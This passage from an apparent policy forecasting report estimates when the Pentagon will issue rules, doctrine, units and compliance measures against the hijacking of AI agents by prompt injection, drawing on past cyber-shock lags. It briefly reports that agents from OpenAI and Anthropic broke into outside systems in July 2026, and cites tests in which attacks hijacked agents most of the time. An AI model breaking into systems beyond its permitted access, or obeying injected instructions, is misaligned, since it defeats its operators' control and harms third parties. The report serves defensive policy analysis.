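This pattern is easy to overstate, because large bureaucracies produce proposals constantly and a historian can find an earlier one for almost any reform. Plans for which no shock came are harder to find. One was the Air Force's proposal for its own major cyber command, which got as far as a provisional headquarters before a crisis over the service's handling of nuclear weapons helped to sink it.

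The type of intrusion also affected the response. The theft of unclassified files rarely led to much change. Forged emails in a command center, a program on a supposedly unreachable network, and an attack on an election got more attention, probably because each undermined something leaders had assumed was safe.

The other recurring trigger is a person or institution that can set a deadline. Congress gave the Pentagon 270 days to produce a zero trust strategy, and the Pentagon delivered it about a month late. The Pentagon also set its own 2016 deadlines for better security habits and still had not met most of them four years later. This comparison exaggerates what Congress can do, because writing a strategy is much easier than changing how millions of people use computers. But the tasks with unknown status were the ones that no one had been told to finish.

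## A forecast for threats to AI agents

The Pentagon will probably issue a binding rule on agent hijacking by the end of 2027, but most of the agents it uses probably won't meet the required controls by the end of 2030. All the probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates as of December 5, 2026, based on how long militaries took to adapt after earlier cyber shocks and adjusted for how AI agents differ.

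### Four questions with checkable answers

A prediction that the Pentagon will "adapt" can't fail, because someone can always point to a new memo or task force. Four narrower questions have clearer answers:

- When will the Pentagon issue a binding rule on agent hijacking? The rule has to apply across the department, name hijacking or prompt injection, and require units to do something about it. It may also cover other threats.
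- When will joint doctrine address hijacking? An approved joint publication has to give commanders guidance on adversaries who take control of friendly agents. A joint doctrine note doesn't count, because it has no authority.
- When will a unit have it as its main task? A standing organization in the department has to exist mainly to protect AI agents from attackers.
- When will most fielded agents meet the required controls? An official count, for example by GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general, has to show that more than half of the agents in regular use comply with the binding rules in force.

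Each answer needs public evidence. A secret order doesn't count until an official confirms it, so the forecast is partly about secrecy.

The Department of War's September instruction on software development, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), orders units to check software against security requirements that include "injection prevention". The phrase almost certainly refers to older attacks like SQL injection rather than prompt injection, because it appears in a list of ordinary software safeguards such as encryption and error handling. The section on AI doesn't mention hijacked agents, so the instruction doesn't settle the first question.

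Advice can become binding. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* had been advisory for at least a year, but units may now use an AI tool to write the department's own software only if the tool's developer followed the guide's requirements.

### From past lags to a probability

Reference class forecasting starts with how similar cases turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in the 1970s, because people who study only their own project tend to be too optimistic about it. Joint doctrine is a good example to work through:

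1. Take the past lags. Doctrine came 52 months after agent.btz and 153 months after the attacks on Estonia, and it still hasn't come 71 months after SolarWinds. The lags of 16 and 19 months, after Eligible Receiver and the 2016 election, are too doubtful to use. Titan Rain and the 2015 theft of personnel records belong in the count because they led to no known doctrine. That makes five cases.
2. Choose a starting date. July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, is one candidate. The end of 2030 is 53 months later.
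3. Count the cases that would have met that date. Only agent.btz would have, and only by a month, so the starting figure is 1 in 5, or 20 percent.
4. Adjust for what is different. The Joint Chiefs revise Joint Publication 3-12, the main doctrine for cyberspace operations, whether or not a shock occurs. Its three editions came 64 and 54 months apart, so the next should come between June 2027 and April 2028.
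5. Estimate the result. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of a new edition by the end of 2030, a 65 percent chance that it covers hijacking, and an 85 percent chance that outsiders can confirm this. Multiplying the three gives 52 percent, or roughly 50.

The adjustment is larger than the starting figure. This is worrying because the 65 percent is a judgment with no data behind it, but ignoring a revision that is nearly due would be worse.

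The table applies the first three steps to all four responses, counting from July 2026.

| Response | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| New organization | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Published doctrine | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Working force | None | None | None |

The row for first orders leaves out Eligible Receiver and agent.btz because their orders came within two months, and more than four months have passed since July without a publicly known order on hijacking. For the last row, the shortest lag on record is the 81 months planned for zero trust, and even that would run past 2030.

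### Where the clock starts

July 2026 is only one possible start date, so the next table applies the median lags to three. June 2027 is a placeholder for a military hijacking that hasn't happened yet.

| Response and median lag | From the January 2025 tests | From the July 2026 incidents | From a hijacking in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, 5 months | June 2025 | December 2026 | November 2027 |
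| New organization, 18 months | July 2026 | January 2028 | December 2028 |
| Published doctrine, 52 months | May 2029 | November 2030 | October 2031 |
| Working force, 115 months | August 2034 | February 2036 | January 2037 |

In January 2025 the US government published tests in which new attacks hijacked an agent 81 percent of the time. The tests probably weren't a shock to the military, because the Pentagon's agent platform was still a year away and they exposed no weakness that commanders faced at the time. All five past orders came within 21 months of a shock, but almost 23 months have passed since the tests without a comparable order. Section 1512 of the defense act, which ordered a policy covering prompt injection, came 11 months after the tests, but it told the defense secretary to write rules and didn't itself change what any unit does.

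After the July 2026 incidents, an Army product manager called one of them a reality check, and Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI to a pending bill. But no outsider had taken over those agents, and the responses mostly concerned the companies that train them. July 2026 is a reasonable date to start counting from, but the incidents were a weak shock.

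The hijacking of a military agent would be a strong shock. Counting from June 2027 moves every date in the table later, which is misleading because a shock doesn't delay work already under way. When an intrusion or exercise hit the military's own networks, orders followed in one or two months. A hijacked agent that leaked a unit's movements would probably prompt a similar response.

Suppose there is about a 20 percent chance that leaders learn of such a hijacking during 2027. If they do, the chance of a public binding rule by the end of that year might be 85 percent, and if they don't, it might be 55 percent. The combined chance is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.55, or 61 percent.

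### Reasons to expect a faster response

In 1997, no one at a meeting with the deputy secretary of defense could tell him who was in charge of fixing the military's networks. Now that cyber commands exist, several commanders could order AI agents off the network within a day. This makes a quick order more likely but a new unit less likely, since a commander can give the job to existing teams.

The Pentagon can still build a headquarters quickly when its leaders want one. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, for drones, is due to begin operating a year after Hegseth announced it, which would be faster than any other headquarters in the record. Vincent reports that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the planners expect the secretary to delegate the powers he already has. They also gave themselves until December 4, 2026, to instruct the services on career fields for robotics. The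 Air Force took about 15 years to get from its first information warfare squadron to a career field for cyberspace officers. No similar effort is under way for people who secure agents.

Guidance on agents also came before any known military disaster involving them. Earlier shocks mostly sped up plans already written, so the April 2026 guidance from the NSA and its partners gives the Pentagon text it could turn into an order within weeks. Having that text adds perhaps ten percentage points to the chance of a rule by the end of 2027, but almost nothing to the chance that units comply, because the advice has been available since April and there is no public evidence of how many follow it.

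Agents might also help to write and enforce controls. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, the Pentagon is testing agents on the paperwork for approving new software, which can take two years. Agents should also be suited to checking settings, since software can check overnight which of 100,000 agents have permission to send mail.

Testing whether an agent resists hijacking is harder, because someone has to invent new attacks. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only a hint about security tests, which are a different kind of evaluation. Faster approval would also put more agents into service sooner, which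 could cancel the benefit.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

Hijacking has no complete fix, so the Pentagon has to order limits on agents instead of a patch whose installation it can track. These limits make agents less useful, and units will ask for exemptions. This is the main reason to expect slow compliance.

AI use is also spreading ahead of the rules. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that more than half of the department's 3.3 million users had tried GenAI.mil, GovCIO Media reported. He described a general approach of fielding technology when it is about 80 percent ready, then finding and fixing what's broken. That approach works for a clumsy interface but is riskier for a security flaw, because an enemy may find the flaw first and keep it secret.

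In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that many agencies are slow to deploy agents because of legitimate security fears, including hijacking. They want clear federal guidance so that agencies can move faster. This argument slightly raises the chance of a security rule, because officials who want to deploy agents quickly would have a reason to support one if they accept it.

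Dependence on private vendors can help or hurt. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that two more commercial chatbots arrived on GenAI.mil in August. The Pentagon can't retrain any of these models itself. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A vendor that makes its model more resistant to hijacking protects every agent running on it, with no work by individual units.

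A vendor can also switch a model off. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and how the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. A unit that had tested its controls on one of those models would have had to retest them on another. Congress may ask vendors for more information. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), a Senate bill would make the Pentagon require new reports from large AI contractors, though its guidance for them would be voluntary.

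Finally, the Pentagon hasn't finished adopting zero trust. Limiting an agent properly requires giving it its own identity, and the Pentagon doesn't expect its new identity service for people until September 2027, so controls on agents can't progress much faster than that work.

### Does AI break the historical pattern?

This forecast assumes that the lags from 1997 to 2020 are still a guide. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to think so in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organizational change to limit how fast AI affects society. If they are right, better models will do little to shorten the time that four services need to agree on doctrine.

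They also argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. Their example is clinical trials, which slow new drugs however fast AI finds them, so the next question is how to make the trials faster. The Pentagon's software approval pilot is an attempt to speed up a similar bottleneck.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation. The Pentagon doesn't fit that claim well, at least for office work. Its staff built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks, and the safeguards are lagging behind.

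The opposing view is that AI moves too fast for old base rates to hold. Drawing on experience at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that defense planning depends on military programs and science advancing at matching speeds, and that AI will break that match. Its best example is protein folding. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years, so a 2016 forecast based on that rate would have been wrong by half a century.

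The newest measurements also suggest that AI capabilities are improving rapidly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found for METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's earlier assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

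If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in the 18 months that a new organization typically takes and about 22,000-fold over the 52-month doctrine lag. The second figure is only illustrative, because the trend may not hold that long. But even if the Joint Chiefs met their 300-day target for writing doctrine, time horizons would grow nearly sevenfold between the first meeting and the signature.

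The disagreement is about how much of each lag consists of work that AI can do. For doctrine, that share is small. Drafting takes only 90 of the 300 days, and most of the rest is consultation. If AI cut drafting to a week, the process would still take 217 days, and the 52-month lag would shrink by less than three months.

Generous and colleagues' examples also all come from science, where a researcher can check an answer against an experiment. METR's finding is likewise strongest on tasks with checkable results. Generous and colleagues' examples of weapons programs support the other side, since even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take about a decade. They describe this slow pace as a danger that calls for reform, but don't claim that reform is happening.

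There is recent evidence that it isn't, at least for doctrine. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. These lessons were still arriving late even though staff officers already had AI to help them write.

Forecasts of when militaries will revise doctrine and create new units should rely mostly on the historical lags. The speed of AI progress matters more for controls that software can check, and it matters a great deal for the threat, because attackers don't need anyone's approval to use a better model. If the threat grows faster than militaries update their rules, the hijacking of a military AI agent becomes more likely. Such an attack is the main way fast AI progress could shorten the lags.

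### The probabilities

The last column assumes that a serious military hijacking becomes public in 2027.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2030, after a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule on agent hijacking | 60% | 80% | 90% | Over 95% |
| Joint doctrine addresses it | 10% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| A unit has it as its main task | 10% | 25% | 40% | 65% |
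| Most fielded agents meet the controls | Under 5% | 10% | 30% | 35% |

The estimate for a binding rule is higher than the historical count of 60 percent because this time Congress has told the Pentagon to write one. Nobody had told it to after Titan Rain or the theft of personnel records, the two cases without any order that lower the count. The Pentagon has a mixed record of meeting Congress's deadlines, though. It delivered its zero trust strategy about a month late, but nearly three years after the law requiring that strategy, it still hadn't finished the zero trust policies for weapons and the equipment that runs bases. A similar delay would put the hijacking policy in late 2028. The policy may also exist already without the public knowing.

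The record of shocks implies a 71 percent chance of a new unit by the end of 2028, which looks too high. Craig's rates for new military cyber units are 9.8 percent a year after a recent attack and 3.1 percent otherwise. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, those rates imply a chance of 34 percent or 12 percent. The forecast here is 40 percent, which is higher than Craig's rates imply because of the record of shocks, but well below 71 percent because his rates are so much lower.

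Two existing bodies come close but wouldn't count. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that the defense act for fiscal 2026 ordered a team to assess AI models by June 2026. The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, according to a LawAI commentary. Either body could easily take on hijacking as one item on a long agenda.

Compliance is the hardest to predict because it depends on who runs the agents. If most of them stay on GenAI.mil, the platform's managers could impose a control on all of them at once, which no one could do across the Pentagon's scattered networks. That possibility accounts for most of the 30 percent. The record of zero trust is evidence against compliance, since it was 14 percent complete near the halfway point. Compliance also depends on staff who know what to look for. The 2026 act requires training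 on AI vulnerabilities, as MeriTalk noted. But the September instruction trains developers to recognize common flaws in AI-written code, and its list of topics doesn't include hostile text that an AI system might read.

The questions are all about the US military because the Pentagon publishes enough to answer them. NATO took about three times as long to publish cyber doctrine after the cyberattacks on Estonia as the Pentagon did after the agent.btz malware, so I would be surprised if NATO published doctrine on hijacked AI agents before 2031.

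### Are five cases enough, and are agents too different?

With only five cases, there would be a one in three chance of the lag for agent hijacking falling outside the range seen so far, even if it were a random draw from the same population. Removing a single case also changes the medians. The median for first orders ranges only from 3.5 to 7 months, but the median for doctrine ranges from about 36 months to more than 61, which moves the forecast date from mid-2029 to late 2031 or later.

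That is why the doctrine estimate relies so heavily on the revision schedule, and why every estimate for 2028 is between 10 and 80 percent. The sample is small, so the probabilities should be cautious, but it is still better than an impression formed from one or two famous cases, usually agent.btz.

A stronger objection is that AI agents differ from networks. Ordinary staff create them by the thousand, private companies control the models inside them, and a hijacked agent acts with genuine credentials. These differences are real, but the lags mostly reflect how long people take to assign authority, agree on wording and train staff, and those steps would be similar for agents. The ban on USB drives already raised the same conflict between safety and usefulness that agents do.

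The objection is strongest for compliance, where the nature of the technology matters most. The 30 percent estimate is too low if a vendor can update every agent overnight, and too high if controls have to change with each new model. The historical record doesn't help to choose between these two cases.

### Events that should change the forecast

Some dates are already fixed, and others depend on attackers.

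| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon publishes its section 1512 policy, with requirements on prompt injection | The first question is answered |
| June 2027 passes, a year after the deadline, with no sign of that policy | Cut the chance of a rule by the end of 2027 from 60% to about 35% |
| The framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027, includes tests for hijacking | Raise compliance by 2030 to about 40% |
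| The final defense act for 2027 keeps the program for reporting AI incidents | Raise the chance that a hijacking becomes known |
| Zero trust or the new identity service misses its September 2027 date by a year or more | Cut compliance by 2030 to about 20% |
| The Joint Chiefs haven't begun revising Joint Publication 3-12 by March 2028 | Cut the chance of doctrine by the end of 2028 to about 5%, since 300 days would no longer fit |
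| A military agent's hijacking becomes public | Use the last column of the forecast |
| A defense withstands attackers who study it and adapt, in independent tests | Raise compliance, and lower the chance of a dedicated unit |

The incident reporting program is easy to overlook, but leaders can't react to a shock that nobody has recognized.

Draft rules sometimes become known before the final rules are issued. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, advisory guidance for Pentagon software teams, cited a draft numbered 8430.AA, apparently an early version of the instruction that took effect in September. A similar reference to a draft on agent security would be a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a rule before one is announced.
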